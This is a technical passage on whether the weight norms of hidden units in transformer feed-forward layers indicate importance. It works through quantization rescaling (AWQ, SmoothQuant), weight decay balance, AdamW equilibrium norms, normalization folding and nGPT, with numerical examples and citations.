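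Nagel and colleagues tested the method on MobileNetV2, an image classifier small enough for phones. They first replaced its activation function, a version of ReLU that caps values at 6, with ordinary ReLU, because the cap would have interfered with rescaling. Equalization left the network's full-precision accuracy at 71.70% but raised its 8-bit accuracy from 0.11% to 69.91%. *Neural Network Quantization with AI Model Efficiency Toolkit (AIMET)* (2022) describes software that performs the procedure with one function call and overwrites the model's weights.

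A further difficulty in language models is that a few channels carry much larger values than the rest. *SmoothQuant* (2022) presents a method that divides such a channel by some factor, multiplies the matching weights in the next matrix by the same factor, and merges the division into the preceding layer. For the up projection, that preceding layer is a normalization layer. In vLLM's example recipe, SmoothQuant moves scale only between normalization layers and the matrices that follow them, and a Huawei toolkit allows no other kind of pair, according to MindStudio's *smooth quant* page. This changes the norms of up rows, because each column of the up projection gets its own factor, but it doesn't move scale between a unit's up row and down column.

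*SmoothQuant+* (2023) adds that trade for gated layers. It divides the up rows by the factors and multiplies the down columns by them.

The same exchange is part of AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, began by asking which weights most need protection from rounding. They rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, to 3 bits but kept 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits. A weight channel here is the set of weights that multiply one input, which in the down projection is a unit's down column. They measured the result by perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

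| What stayed at 16 bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Everything | 10.86 |
| Nothing | 23.54 |
| 1% at random | 24.23 |
| 1% with the largest weight norms | 22.37 |
| 1% with the largest inputs | 11.39 |

Choosing by norm was hardly better than choosing at random. The experiment measures sensitivity to rounding, not the effect of deleting a channel, and it pools all of the model's matrices, so it doesn't settle whether norms predict causal importance. But it shows that a channel's norm can be a poor predictor of sensitivity to rounding even in a model that nobody has rescaled.

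Storing a few channels at higher precision is awkward for hardware, so AWQ rounds everything and protects the important channels by scaling. It multiplies a channel's weights by a factor s before rounding and divides the channel's input by s. If the step size stays the same, the rounding error in that channel's contribution shrinks by a factor of s. Doubling the weights in the 1% of channels with the largest inputs lowered perplexity to 11.92. Quadrupling them gave 12.36, because larger weights more often increase the step size for neighboring weights. The full method sets each factor to the average size of the channel's input raised to a power between 0 and 1, and searches for the best power.

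For Llama models, vLLM's *AWQ Quantization* page lists the up projection and the down projection as one of the pairs to rescale. The code in vLLM's *llmcompressor.modifiers.awq* divides each row of the up projection by its unit's factor and multiplies the matching column of the down projection by the same factor. AMD's *Introduction to AWQ Algorithm* includes this pair in its Llama 3 configuration, and MindStudio's *awq smooth* page includes it for gated layers in general. A Llama model compressed with one of these recipes therefore has up-projection rows whose norms differ from those in Meta's original.

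Units that produce large values tend to get large factors, so their up rows shrink and their down columns grow. If the search selects a power of one half, a unit whose average value is 16 times another's gets a factor 4 times as large. By default, vLLM's version also accounts for the size of the weights, so this ratio can differ. In a model compressed this way, a ranking by up-row norm still tends to place the units that produce the largest values too low, and those may well be the ones a researcher is looking for.

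vLLM's tool may rescale a layer even if the user has exempted it from quantization. Weights stored at 16 bits can therefore have new norms too, so checking whether a matrix has been quantized doesn't rule out rescaling. If the original model is available, you can recover each unit's factor exactly, apart from rounding error, by dividing the norm of its down column in the compressed model by the norm of that column in the original.

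In models with plain GELU, the up rows can't absorb the division. AutoAWQ, an earlier implementation whose code is in Gemfury's *autoawq / quantize / scale.py*, instead wraps the activation function in a module that holds the factors, and multiplies the down columns to compensate. The up rows keep their norms while the down columns change, so even the product of the two norms changes. A script that reads only the two weight matrices would miss the factors in the wrapper and report that some units had become more important, although the model's output was the same.

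## How does weight decay choose one scale among many?

Training has usually influenced a unit's scale before quantization tools change it. The loss alone doesn't depend on how that scale is split between the up row and the down column, but weight decay can favor one split because it acts on the size of the weights. Classical weight decay comes from an L2 penalty of λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights, where λ sets the strength.

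### The cheapest version of a hidden unit

Take a ReLU or SwiGLU unit with up row u and down column d. Multiplying u by c and dividing d by c changes the unit's share of the sum of squares to

c²‖u‖² + ‖d‖²/c² = (c‖u‖ − ‖d‖/c)² + 2‖u‖‖d‖

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero when c‖u‖ = ‖d‖/c, which gives c = √(‖d‖/‖u‖). The version of the unit with the smallest penalty is therefore the balanced one, whose up row and down column have equal norms. Its penalty is 2‖u‖‖d‖, twice the norm product.

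In the two-unit example, balancing lowers the sum of squared norms from 17 to 8 for unit A, whose norms were 1 and 4, and from 5 to 4 for unit B, whose norms were 2 and 1.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PathProx*, call the general result the neural balance theorem. It concerns homogeneous units, whose output is multiplied by the same factor as their input for any positive factor. If a network has the smallest sum of squared weights that can compute its function, then the input and output weights of each homogeneous unit have equal norms. Otherwise, rescaling a unit with unequal norms would reduce the sum without changing the function. This argument doesn't depend on the rest of the network, so the theorem holds for any architecture. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, trace an early version to 1998 and say that it became well known only after its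 rediscovery in 2015.

In a SwiGLU layer, the theorem applies to the up row and the down column but doesn't determine the norm of the gate row. In a ReLU layer, the balance is ‖u‖² + b² = ‖d‖² if the penalty includes the bias b, and ‖u‖ = ‖d‖ if it doesn't. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) note in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* that the theorem holds whether or not the penalty includes biases.

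### A price on the norm product

Balancing a unit does not reduce accuracy, so an L2 penalty amounts to a penalty of λ times the norm product of each unit. Yang and colleagues prove that minimizing the loss plus the norm-product penalty gives the same solutions as minimizing the loss plus the L2 penalty, once you balance the units.

Written this way, the penalty is linear in each unit's norm product, so it can reduce that product to exactly zero, which is hard to see from the sum of squares. Suppose the loss depends on one unit's norm product p as (p − a)²/2, which is lowest at p = a. Adding λp moves the best value to a − λ, or to zero if a is smaller than λ. Adding a squared penalty, λp²/2, would instead move it to a/(1 + λ), which is positive whenever a is. With λ = 0.5, a unit with a = 2 keeps a norm product of 1.5 under the linear penalty and 1.33 under the squared one. A unit with a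 = 0.4 has a norm product of zero under the linear penalty and 0.27 under the squared one.

An L2 penalty on individual weights therefore favors networks in which many units have all their weights at zero. Parhi and Nowak call this "the secret sparsity of weight decay". The penalty is equivalent to what statisticians call the group lasso, which here is the sum of the down-column norms after every up row is rescaled to length 1.

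Weight decay also favors units that write to several channels. Two units with identical up rows of length 1 and down columns (3, 0) and (0, 4) have norm products that add up to 7. A single unit with the same up row and the down column (3, 4) produces the same output as the two combined, but its norm product is 5. Shenouda and colleagues call this preference neuron sharing.

This gives the norm product a meaning at the optimum, where a unit survives only if it lowers the loss by enough to offset the penalty on its norms. But Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds the sparse solutions, even though they exist. Their algorithm, PathProx, includes a step that sets a weak unit's weights exactly to zero. In a network trained the usual way, a unit with a small norm product may be one that training hadn't finished removing.

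### Squared ReLU settles at a different ratio

With squared ReLU, multiplying the up row by c means dividing the down column by c². The unit's share of the sum of squares becomes

c²‖u‖² + ‖d‖²/c⁴

At c = 1 the slope of this expression is 2‖u‖² − 4‖d‖². If the unit is already at the scale with the smallest weight decay penalty, the slope must be zero, so ‖u‖² = 2‖d‖². The up row is then about 1.41 times as long as the down column. Finding this ratio in a model such as Nemotron-4 therefore doesn't mean that weight decay has failed to balance the layer.

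Rescaling a squared-ReLU unit preserves ‖u‖²‖d‖ instead of the norm product. At the scale that minimizes the weight decay penalty, this quantity equals ‖u‖³/√2, so ranking units by up-row norm gives the same order as ranking them by the preserved quantity. Weight decay also favors fewer units more strongly than it does with ReLU. Doubling a ReLU unit's contribution doubles its penalty, while doubling a squared-ReLU unit's contribution multiplies the penalty by only about 1.59. One squared-ReLU unit therefore has a smaller penalty than two half as strong that together make the same contribution.

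### The best case for raw norms

In an exactly balanced ReLU or SwiGLU layer, the up-row norm is the square root of the norm product. The units therefore rank in the same order by up-row norm, down-column norm, norm product, or the sum of squared norms that Gurnee and colleagues used. Unit 1 had the longest up row in the toy layer, but balancing gives norms of about 0.71, 1.50 and 2.69, which puts it last.

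There is also a direct link to the loss. Suppose training has reached a point where the loss plus the L2 penalty is flat. The slope of the loss with respect to d must then cancel the slope of the penalty, which is λd. Multiplying d by 1 − ε, for some small ε, therefore raises the loss by about

ελ‖d‖²

In a balanced unit, ‖d‖² is the norm product, so if the unit's norms are twice as large, shrinking its contribution by 1% does four times as much damage. A unit's causal importance includes the effect of scaling it down, so the norm measures causal importance exactly for small changes.

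The link is weaker when a unit is removed completely. If the network has a single hidden layer and a convex loss (one that never curves downward as the output changes), removing a unit raises the training loss by at least λ times its norm product, and possibly by much more. In a transformer, later layers can magnify or offset the damage, so even this lower bound no longer holds.

This result requires training to come close to a flat point, but language-model runs usually stop after a set amount of data or computing time. It also requires both matrices to have the same decay. If the up projection has decay λᵤ and the down projection has decay λ_d, the balance becomes λᵤ‖u‖² = λ_d‖d‖². With four times as much decay on the up projection, every up row ends up half as long as its down column. The order of units within the layer stays the same, but an up row from that layer is no longer comparable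 with one from a layer that has equal decay. If only one of the matrices has decay, no choice of scale minimizes the penalty, because moving more scale into the other matrix always lowers it. A learned multiplier without decay can absorb scale in the same way.

GPT-2 uses plain GELU layers, which have no exact rescaling symmetry, so the balance theorem doesn't apply to it. The formula ελ‖d‖² still applies because its derivation involves only the down column. At a flat point of an L2-penalized loss, the norm of the down column would therefore be a better measure of importance in GPT-2 than the norm of the up row.

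Finally, the argument requires a true L2 penalty, and most language models are trained without one. This matters because of how training reaches the balance.

### What gradient descent conserves

Write ∂L/∂u and ∂L/∂d for the gradients of the loss, which have one entry for each weight in u and d. Because the exchange between u and d leaves the loss unchanged, its derivative with respect to c is zero at c = 1:

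u·∂L/∂u − d·∂L/∂d = 0

Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the up row changes at the rate −∂L/∂u, so its squared norm changes at the rate −2u·∂L/∂u. The squared norm of the down column changes at the rate −2d·∂L/∂d. These two rates are equal, so the difference ‖u‖² − ‖d‖² stays fixed throughout training. Du, Hu and Lee proved this for every hidden unit of a network with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018).

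*Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) extends the analysis to the activations of current language models. In a SwiGLU layer, gradient flow conserves this difference for each hidden unit, and the gate row doesn't appear in any conserved quantity. In plain GELU and SiLU layers, only constants stay fixed regardless of the training data. These results still hold when the layer's output is added to the residual stream, because *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) shows that a block has the same conservation laws with and without such a skip connection.

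Without decay, a unit's scale depends partly on its initial random weights. Du and colleagues use the conservation law to explain why networks often look balanced anyway. If an up row and a down column start with norms of 1 and 0.5, their squared norms differ by 0.75, and the law keeps that difference fixed. Once the down column's norm has grown to 3, the up row's norm must be √9.75, or about 3.12. The ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.04 because both norms grew, and a unit that barely grows keeps most of its original imbalance.

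### How an L2 penalty removes the difference

Weight decay multiplies both of a unit's vectors by the same factor, so decay alone doesn't change the ratio of their lengths. The loss gradient balances them by adding equal amounts to both squared norms as it replaces what decay removes.

Suppose decay and the loss gradient take turns acting on unit A, whose norms are 1 and 4. Decay halves both norms, to 0.5 and 2, which leaves their ratio at 4 but reduces their product from 4 to 1. If the loss is lowest when the product is 4, the gradient then adds 2.29 to each squared norm (0.25 and 4), bringing the norms to about 1.59 and 2.51. Their product is 4 again, but the longer norm is now only 1.57 times the shorter. In real training, both effects operate at every step.

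*Neural Mechanics* gives the rate. With an L2 penalty, gradient flow shrinks the difference between the squared norms by a factor of e^(−2λt), where t is the learning rate η times the number of steps. The difference halves every

ln 2 / (2ηλ) steps

One run in that paper used a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, which gives a half-life of about 34,700 steps. Training lasted 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 labeled images, with 256 images per step, or about 39,000 steps in total. Slightly more than half of the initial difference would therefore disappear by the end. With λ = 0.005, which the paper also used, the half-life is 693 steps, or less than two epochs.

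*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), a study of training with momentum, describes the same slowness more generally. It treats directions that leave a model's predictions unchanged as slow modes, because only weight decay pulls the weights back along them.

The finite steps of real training disturb the conservation law even without decay. Each step of gradient descent adds η²(‖∂L/∂u‖² − ‖∂L/∂d‖²) to the difference ‖u‖² − ‖d‖². *Neural Mechanics* tested a formula that includes this effect on VGG-16, an image classifier with ReLU activations, by tracking the difference in squared norms between two neighboring convolutional layers. The predictions matched the measurements almost perfectly. With strong decay the difference shrank exponentially toward zero, while with weaker decay it changed in more complicated ways.

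*Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that in SwiGLU, multiplying an up row by c and dividing the down column by c makes the up row's gradient c times smaller and the down column's gradient c times larger. The additional term is therefore negative when the up row is very long, which reduces the imbalance. But the term is zero only when the two gradients have equal norms, and they may not when the two sets of weights have equal norms. Large learning rates can therefore keep a unit somewhat away from exact balance.

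### AdamW follows different rules

Most language models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A typical weight therefore moves by an amount set mainly by the learning rate, whether its gradients are large or small. AdamW also decouples the decay from the gradient. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, without passing the decay through that division. Penalizing squared weights and shrinking them directly are equivalent in plain gradient descent but not in AdamW, so the points where AdamW settles are not in general minima of an L2-penalized loss.

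AdamW also breaks the conservation law. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, illustrates this with a model with two weights, a and b, and the loss (ab)²/2. If the weights start at a = 2 and b = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no decay, the gradients are 0.5 and 2, and gradient descent moves the weights to 1.95 and 0.3. The difference a² − b² falls only from 3.75 to 3.71. Adam's first step moves both weights by 0.1, to 1.9 and 0.4, and the difference falls to 3.45. Adam's division rescales the two gradients by different amounts, so their effects on the squared norms no longer cancel.

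Kim proves that this dependence on scale is common. Two versions of a model that compute the same function generally stop doing so after one update at the same learning rate with gradient descent, AdamW, Lion (which uses only the sign of each update) or Shampoo (which adjusts updates using the structure of a whole matrix). With Adam, an up row that is c times longer would need steps c times larger to stay equivalent, but it gets steps of about the same size.

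Rescaling can have a large effect on later training. Kim took partly trained SwiGLU models with 123.8 million parameters and rescaled pairs of matrices in their attention and feed-forward layers, which changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more steps, however, the rescaled models reached an average perplexity of 24.62, against 20.84 for the originals. When Kim rebalanced the pairs at the restart and every 50 steps afterward, the perplexity was 20.85.

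In a larger experiment, AdamW had not restored balance after 10,000 steps, though this does not show that it never would. Kim took a SwiGLU model with 1.2 billion parameters, multiplied each up projection by a factor that grew with depth, divided the down projection by the same factor, and then trained the model. The factor was 67 in the deepest layer, which multiplied the ratio of the two matrices' norms by about 4,400. At the end of training, the largest ratio in any layer was still about 63, and perplexity was 221, compared with 24 for an unedited run.

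But this run was too short to settle the matter. With a decay of 0.1 and the learning rate at its peak of 0.0003, decay would need about 11,600 steps to halve the square of an oversized norm. Random updates can lengthen a short vector quickly, but a long one shrinks only through decay. A final ratio near 63 is therefore consistent with the updates quickly rebuilding the down projection from almost nothing while the up projection stayed close to 67 times its normal size.

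### The norm that AdamW settles at

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, work out where these two effects cancel. Consider an up row with n weights. On each step, decay multiplies its squared norm by (1 − ηλ)². The gradient part of the update moves each weight by roughly η, so this part has a squared length of about η²n. (Momentum spreads the effect of each batch over many steps, but Kosson and colleagues show that its total has this size.)

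Suppose that the gradients consist mostly of noise from the random choice of training text. The gradient part then points outward as often as inward, and on average it is at right angles to the row. By Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths add up, so

new ‖u‖² = (1 − ηλ)² ‖u‖² + η²n

At equilibrium the new and old values are equal. Solving for the norm and dropping a very small term gives

‖u‖ = √(ηn / 2λ)

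Kim's 1.2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 channels and 5,504 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. If its learning rate stayed at 0.0003, with a decay of 0.1, the formula would give these norms:

| Vector | Number of weights | Equilibrium norm |
|---|---|---|
| Up row | 2,048 | 1.75 |
| Gate row | 2,048 | 1.75 |
| Down column | 2,048 | 1.75 |
| Output row | 5,504 | 2.87 |

The up row and the down column tend to the same norm here because they have the same number of weights. The calculation doesn't use the exchange of scale between them, so the gate row, whose scale isn't free, gets the same norm, and the formula applies equally well to a GELU layer. Equal up and down norms in a model trained with AdamW are therefore weak evidence that the balance theorem explains them.

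The equilibrium norm is also weak evidence that norms measure importance. Its formula contains only the learning rate, the decay and the number of weights, so it gives every up row in the layer the same norm. A unit whose gradients are 100 times larger than another's gets no larger norm, because AdamW divides out the size of the gradients. Under the same analysis, the equilibrium norm depends on gradient size for gradient descent with momentum and for Adam with an ordinary L2 penalty. The defense of raw norms is much weaker with AdamW. Equal norms would let the up row's norm stand in for the norm product, but that product would then be nearly the same for every unit.

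Real rows do differ, because gradients aren't pure noise. Suppose that the normalized update, before multiplication by η, has a small average component r pointing outward along the row. Adding it to the same calculation gives

‖u‖ = (r + √(r² + 2ηλn)) / 2λ

With r = 0, this is the earlier formula. With r = 0.1 in the example above, the norm rises by about a third, from 1.75 to 2.32. This consistent push is only about 0.2% of the length that the whole normalized update can have, which is about 45 (the square root of 2,048).

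This restores some meaning to the norm, but a different meaning from the one an L2 penalty would give it. AdamW divides the average gradient by its typical size, so r reflects how consistently the gradients push the row to grow. A unit with weak but steady gradients can end up with a longer row than a unit with strong gradients that keep changing direction, even if removing the second unit would do more damage.

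Kosson and colleagues present the random walk as a simplification and report that its predictions held well for a variety of networks. Strictly, their formula for the norm applies only to weight vectors whose length doesn't affect the network's output because a normalization layer cancels it. An up row doesn't meet this condition, since doubling it doubles the up value. The formula is better as an estimate of a typical norm than as a prediction for any particular unit.

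By this estimate, doubling the learning rate makes the equilibrium norm 41% larger, and quadrupling the weight decay halves it. Two models may therefore have different row norms only because their learning rates or weight decay settings differed.

A row's final norm also depends on how long training lasts. In the example, a row that starts with norm 0.9 would reach about 1.35 after 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate and 1.64 after 30,000. Most training runs lower the learning rate toward the end. If it falls to a tenth of its peak, the equilibrium norm drops from 1.75 to 0.55, but the half-life grows from 11,600 steps to about 116,000. The row may then never get close to its new equilibrium, and its final norm will depend mostly on the earlier part of the run.

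Muon, a newer optimizer that some recent language models use for their weight matrices, adjusts each matrix's update as a whole to make the update's singular values, its stretching factors in different directions, roughly equal. This also removes the overall size of the gradient, so Kim's proof applies to Muon too. But equal singular values don't give the rows equal lengths. In an up projection with more hidden units than channels, one unit's row can receive a much larger update than another's, so the random-walk argument no longer gives every unit the same norm, even with pure noise. Some versions of Muon also scale the update according to the matrix's shape, which can give the up and down projections different typical norms despite equal decay.

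## What do normalization layers and the choice of parameterization do to the norm?

Weight decay can determine how a unit's scale is divided between its up row and its down column, but the up row also shares scale with the normalization layer before it. RMSNorm divides the residual-stream vector by its root mean square to give x̂, then multiplies each channel of x̂ by a learned number. These numbers form the normalization gain γ, so the feed-forward layer's input is x = γ ⊙ x̂.

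### The gain before the layer

Suppose a layer has two channels with gains 1 and 3, and two hidden units with up rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose norms are 2 and 1. If x̂ is (1, 1), the layer's input is (1, 3), and the rows' dot products with it are 2 and 3.

Folding moves the gains into the matrix. You multiply the first entry of every up row by 1 and the second by 3, then set both gains to 1. The rows become (2, 0) and (0, 3) and the layer's input becomes (1, 1), so the dot products are still 2 and 3. But the norms are now 2 and 3, so the second row has the larger norm instead of the first.

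The norm product doesn't remove this ambiguity, because folding changes the row norms but not the down columns. If both down columns have length 1, the norm products are 2 and 1 before folding and 2 and 3 afterwards.

This exchange happens before the activation function, so it is exact for every activation, including GELU. It therefore applies to GPT-2, which has no exact exchange between up rows and down columns. In a SwiGLU layer, it also changes the gate rows, whose norms the exchange between up rows and down columns does not affect.

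Each channel has one free factor, which all the hidden units share. The squared norm of a folded row is Σⱼ γⱼ²uⱼ², which has the same form as the squared norm of a rescaled output row, so the same limits on reordering apply. Folding can also change a row's direction, as rescaling can for output rows. For example, gains of 1 and 3 turn the row (1, 1) into (1, 3).

The folded version is a good choice among the many equivalent ones because its norm determines how large the dot product can get. RMSNorm gives x̂ the same length, √n, for every token, so the dot product's maximum is √n times the folded norm. The unfolded norm gives no such limit unless you also know the gains.

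The folded norm limits how large a row's output can be, but the typical output can be much smaller, because RMSNorm fixes only the size of the whole vector and some channels can still carry much larger numbers than others. If x̂ is usually close to (1.4, 0.2), which also has a root mean square of 1, the folded rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) usually produce about 2.8 and 0.6, so the row with the smaller folded norm produces the larger value.

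### What folding touches

Folding the gain in front of a feed-forward layer into that layer's weights changes the up projection and, in a gated layer, the gate matrix, but not the down projection. The gain in front of an attention layer goes into that layer's query, key and value matrices, and the final gain goes into the matrix that scores the possible next tokens.

LayerNorm needs two more steps, because it subtracts the mean of the vector before dividing and adds a learned bias β at the end. The up projection turns β into a constant, Uβ, which can be added to the layer's bias b. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that neighboring layers can absorb the centering, the gain and the bias, but not the division by the standard deviation. The standard deviation differs from token to token, so a fixed matrix can't perform the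 division.

Centering creates another ambiguity because it makes the entries of x̂ add up to zero. Once γ is folded into a row of the up-projection, adding the same constant to every entry of that row doesn't change its dot product with x̂. For example, the folded rows (3, 1) and (1.5, −1.5) have norms of about 3.16 and 2.12. Subtracting each row's mean gives (1, −1) and (1.5, −1.5), with norms of about 1.41 and 2.12, so the order flips again. The mean has to be subtracted after folding, because the entries of γ ⊙ x̂ don't generally add up to zero.

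If every layer reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, adding a constant to every entry of a down column also leaves the model's output unchanged, because the next centering step removes whatever a unit adds equally to all channels. In a toy model with two channels, centering can remove most of a column. For example, (3, 4) becomes (−0.5, 0.5), and its norm drops from 5 to 0.71. With 1,024 channels, a column that points in a random direction loses only about 0.05% of its length, so centering matters mainly for units that shift all channels in the same direction.

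The TransformerLens reference page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes one function that folds the normalization layers and centers the matrices that read from them, and another that centers the weights that write to the residual stream. For RMSNorm models, users should switch off bias folding and the centering of the reading matrices, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean.

TransformerLens used to fold and center by default when it loaded a model. The new loader in version 3 keeps the published weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. The library's page on *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* says that most research code written for the old loader assumes the processed weights. The same code can therefore rank GPT-2's hidden units differently depending on which loader supplied the weights, although the model predicts the same probabilities either way.

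Folding also helps with compressed models. SmoothQuant moves scale between a normalization gain and the matrix after it, which changes the unfolded norms but leaves the folded ones the same, apart from rounding.

### Whether the gain decays

An L2 penalty on both the gain and the matrices would be smallest when the scale is split between them so that the square of each gain equals the sum of the squares of all the weights that read its channel. This follows from the same calculation as for an up row and a down column. In Kim's 1.2-billion-parameter model, 11,008 up and gate weights read each channel. If the gain is 1 and the weights have the typical size that AdamW's equilibrium norm implies, their squares add up to about 16.5. Doubling the gain and halving the weights would then minimize the penalty.

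However, most training recipes exempt the gain from weight decay, which Kosson and colleagues call common and good practice. No division of scale between the gain and the weights then minimizes the penalty, just as when only one of two matrices has decay. Two models that compute the same function can have quite different unfolded norms only because one was trained with decay on the gains and the other was not.

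With AdamW, the exemption seems to let the gain learn a scale that the matrix can't. Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learnable Multipliers* on the matrix that scores the next token in a 0.5-billion-parameter model that combines attention with another kind of sequence layer. They varied the matrix's learning rate η and decay λ in opposite directions. This changes the equilibrium norm, which is proportional to √(η/λ), but keeps the product ηλ fixed, and with it the relative size of each update.

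With ordinary learned gains in front of the matrix, the final loss barely changed, because the gains compensated for the size of the matrix. Freezing the gains at 1 made the loss worse at extreme settings. The norm of the matrix followed √(η/λ) in nearly every run. The exception was the frozen-gain model at the smallest scales, where the need to produce scores of a useful size moved the norm away from its equilibrium.

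Velikanov and colleagues also ran AdamW on random numbers in place of gradients. With strong decay, the simulated norm of the matrix matched the real one throughout training, and with weak decay it came close. The same simulation failed completely for the gains. This suggests that the matrix's overall norm contains almost no information about the training text, while the gains do contain some. But this result is about the norm of the whole matrix, and the norms of single rows could still differ for reasons that noise doesn't explain.

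### Normalization after the layer

Some model families normalize a feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do this in addition to normalizing the input, and Ai2's OLMo 2 does it instead. If y is the layer's usual output, the stream receives

γ′ ⊙ y / RMS(y)

where γ′ is the gain of this second normalization layer. Multiplying the whole down projection and the output bias by 10 multiplies both y and its root mean square by 10, so the factor cancels (except for a tiny constant that normalization layers add to avoid dividing by zero). In ReLU and SwiGLU layers, multiplying all the up rows by a common factor cancels in the same way, provided that any biases scale to match.

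Suppose the two units in one such layer have norm products of 4 and 2, and the two units in another have 3 and 1. Multiplying the second layer's down projection by 10 changes its norm products to 30 and 10. The order within that layer stays the same, but both of its units now rank above both units of the first layer. Norm products in these models can therefore be used to compare units within a layer but not between layers.

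The scale cancels only when the whole layer is multiplied by the same factor. If you double one down-projection column and leave the others unchanged, the output changes. Kosson and colleagues point out that LayerNorm makes only whole layers insensitive to scale, whereas batch normalization, which image networks often use, makes each neuron insensitive separately.

You can't fold the second gain, γ′, into the down projection, because multiplying the rows of D by different numbers would change RMS(y). But γ′ still affects how much each unit adds to the output. With γ′ = (1, 3), the down columns (2, 0) and (0, 1) add vectors whose lengths are in the ratio 2 to 3, although the columns' norms are in the ratio 2 to 1. Multiplying each down column by γ′ channel by channel before taking its norm accounts for this when comparing units within the layer.

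In these models, removing a unit also slightly rescales what every other unit writes, and the damage from an ablation includes this change. In the toy layer, units 1 and 2 wrote (1, 0) and (2, 4), which add up to (3, 4). Without unit 1 the output is (2, 4), which is shorter, so a normalization layer would scale it up by about 12%.

The overall size of such a down projection also means little after training. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* that when scale has no effect on the loss, the gradient is always at right angles to the weights. Each step therefore lengthens the weights, as noisy updates do, even though a larger norm does not fit the data any better.

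### One scale for the whole residual stream

A model without normalization after each layer can still be rescaled as a whole. If every layer normalizes the residual stream before reading it, and a final normalization layer comes before the next-token scores, the overall scale of the stream has no effect. You can double the token embeddings (the vectors that start the stream), any position embeddings, the outputs of all the attention layers and all the down projections, along with any output biases, without changing the model's predictions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so you also have to halve the gain and bias of its final LayerNorm.

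This multiplies every down column in the model by the same number, so norm products can still be compared between layers of one model, but not between two models or two checkpoints of one training run. Velikanov and colleagues call this freedom a normalization symmetry and found that training drifts along it. When they added learned multipliers without decay, the layers' outputs kept growing.

The common scale also affects the score that Gurnee and colleagues used for GPT-2, the squared norm of a unit's input weights plus that of its output weights. Suppose one unit has input norm 3 and output norm 1, and another has input norm 1 and output norm 2, so their scores are 10 and 5. Doubling the scale of the stream doubles only the output norms, which changes the scores to 13 and 17 and reverses the ranking. GELU rules out moving scale between a single unit's input and output weights, but it doesn't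 prevent this reversal. The product of the two norms preserves the ranking, since the products go from 3 and 2 to 6 and 4.

| Where the freedom comes from | Free factors | Weights that change | Comparison of norm products that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain before the layer | one per channel | all up and gate rows | only after folding |
| Normalization after the layer | one per layer | all down columns in the layer | within a layer |
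| Residual-stream scale | one per model | everything that writes to the stream | within a model |

A comparison between layers can be misleading even when rescaling doesn't affect it. The residual stream often grows as layers add to it, so a contribution of a given length changes the stream's direction less in a late layer than in an early one.

### Weight normalization and nGPT

Some model designs separate the scale of a weight vector from its direction. In 2016, Salimans and Kingma introduced weight normalization, which stores a vector v and a number s and uses

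w = s v / ‖v‖

as the weights. The length of v has no effect on the function, so the norm of the stored row means nothing. The norm of the effective row is the absolute value of s. This makes the norm easy to find but doesn't make it a measure of importance. In a ReLU layer you can still double s for an up row and halve the unit's down column.

*nGPT* goes further and rescales every up row, gate row and down column to length 1 after each training step, so ranking the hidden units by raw norm would tie them all. There is no gain before the layer, and each hidden unit has one learned factor for its up value and another for its gate value.

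The factor on the up value replaces the norm product, since both vectors have length 1 and scale can't be shifted between them. This factor is comparable only within a layer, because *nGPT* also normalizes the feed-forward output, which cancels any factor common to all the up values. The layer's overall contribution depends on separate learned step sizes, one per channel, which control how far the residual stream moves toward the layer's output. For feed-forward layers, these step sizes averaged 0.37 in a 24-layer model and 0.32 in a 36-layer one.

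The most informative result for row norms comes from an ablation that replaced the learned factors in the attention and feed-forward layers with constants and used a single learned scale for the next-token scores. The model became only slightly less accurate, even though all the hidden units in a layer then had the same norms and factors. A transformer can evidently work well without differences in norm between its units, so whatever makes some units more important must come from their directions and the inputs that activate them. We can't infer from this result whether norm differences are informative in a model that has them.

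*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) extended the method to models with up to 30 billion parameters. Its main experiments use squared ReLU, and the learned factor is applied before the squaring. A unit with a factor of 2 therefore contributes four times as much to the layer's output as an otherwise identical unit with a factor of 1, so the square of the factor is a fairer score than the factor itself.

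The code multiplies some of these factors by a constant before using them, so the values stored in a file can differ from the ones the model uses. In the newer recipe, a step size stored as 1 acts as 0.1. Loshchilov and Ginsburg also warn of a common bug in distributed training, in which the code normalizes the model's copy of the weights but not the copy that the optimizer updates. The norms may therefore not be 1 and are worth checking.

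They also tracked the learned scales on the next-token scores in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens. After an initial phase, the average scale grew with the logarithm of training time. In an ordinary transformer, the row norms of the output matrix scale these scores instead, so if they grew similarly, they would depend on how long training lasted.

### Learnable multipliers

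Velikanov and colleagues kept the ordinary matrices and their weight decay but attached learned multipliers to them. The effective weight in row i and column j is

rᵢ Wᵢⱼ cⱼ

where r holds one number per row and c one per column. The stored matrix W stays near its equilibrium norm, while the multipliers can learn a different scale. The gradient for rᵢ adds up contributions from the whole row, which averages out much of the noise, and Velikanov and colleagues suggest that this is why multipliers don't drift outward as single weights do. After training, they can merge the multipliers into the matrix. The norm of a merged row then includes the learned scale, while the norm of a stored row mostly reflects the learning rate and the decay.

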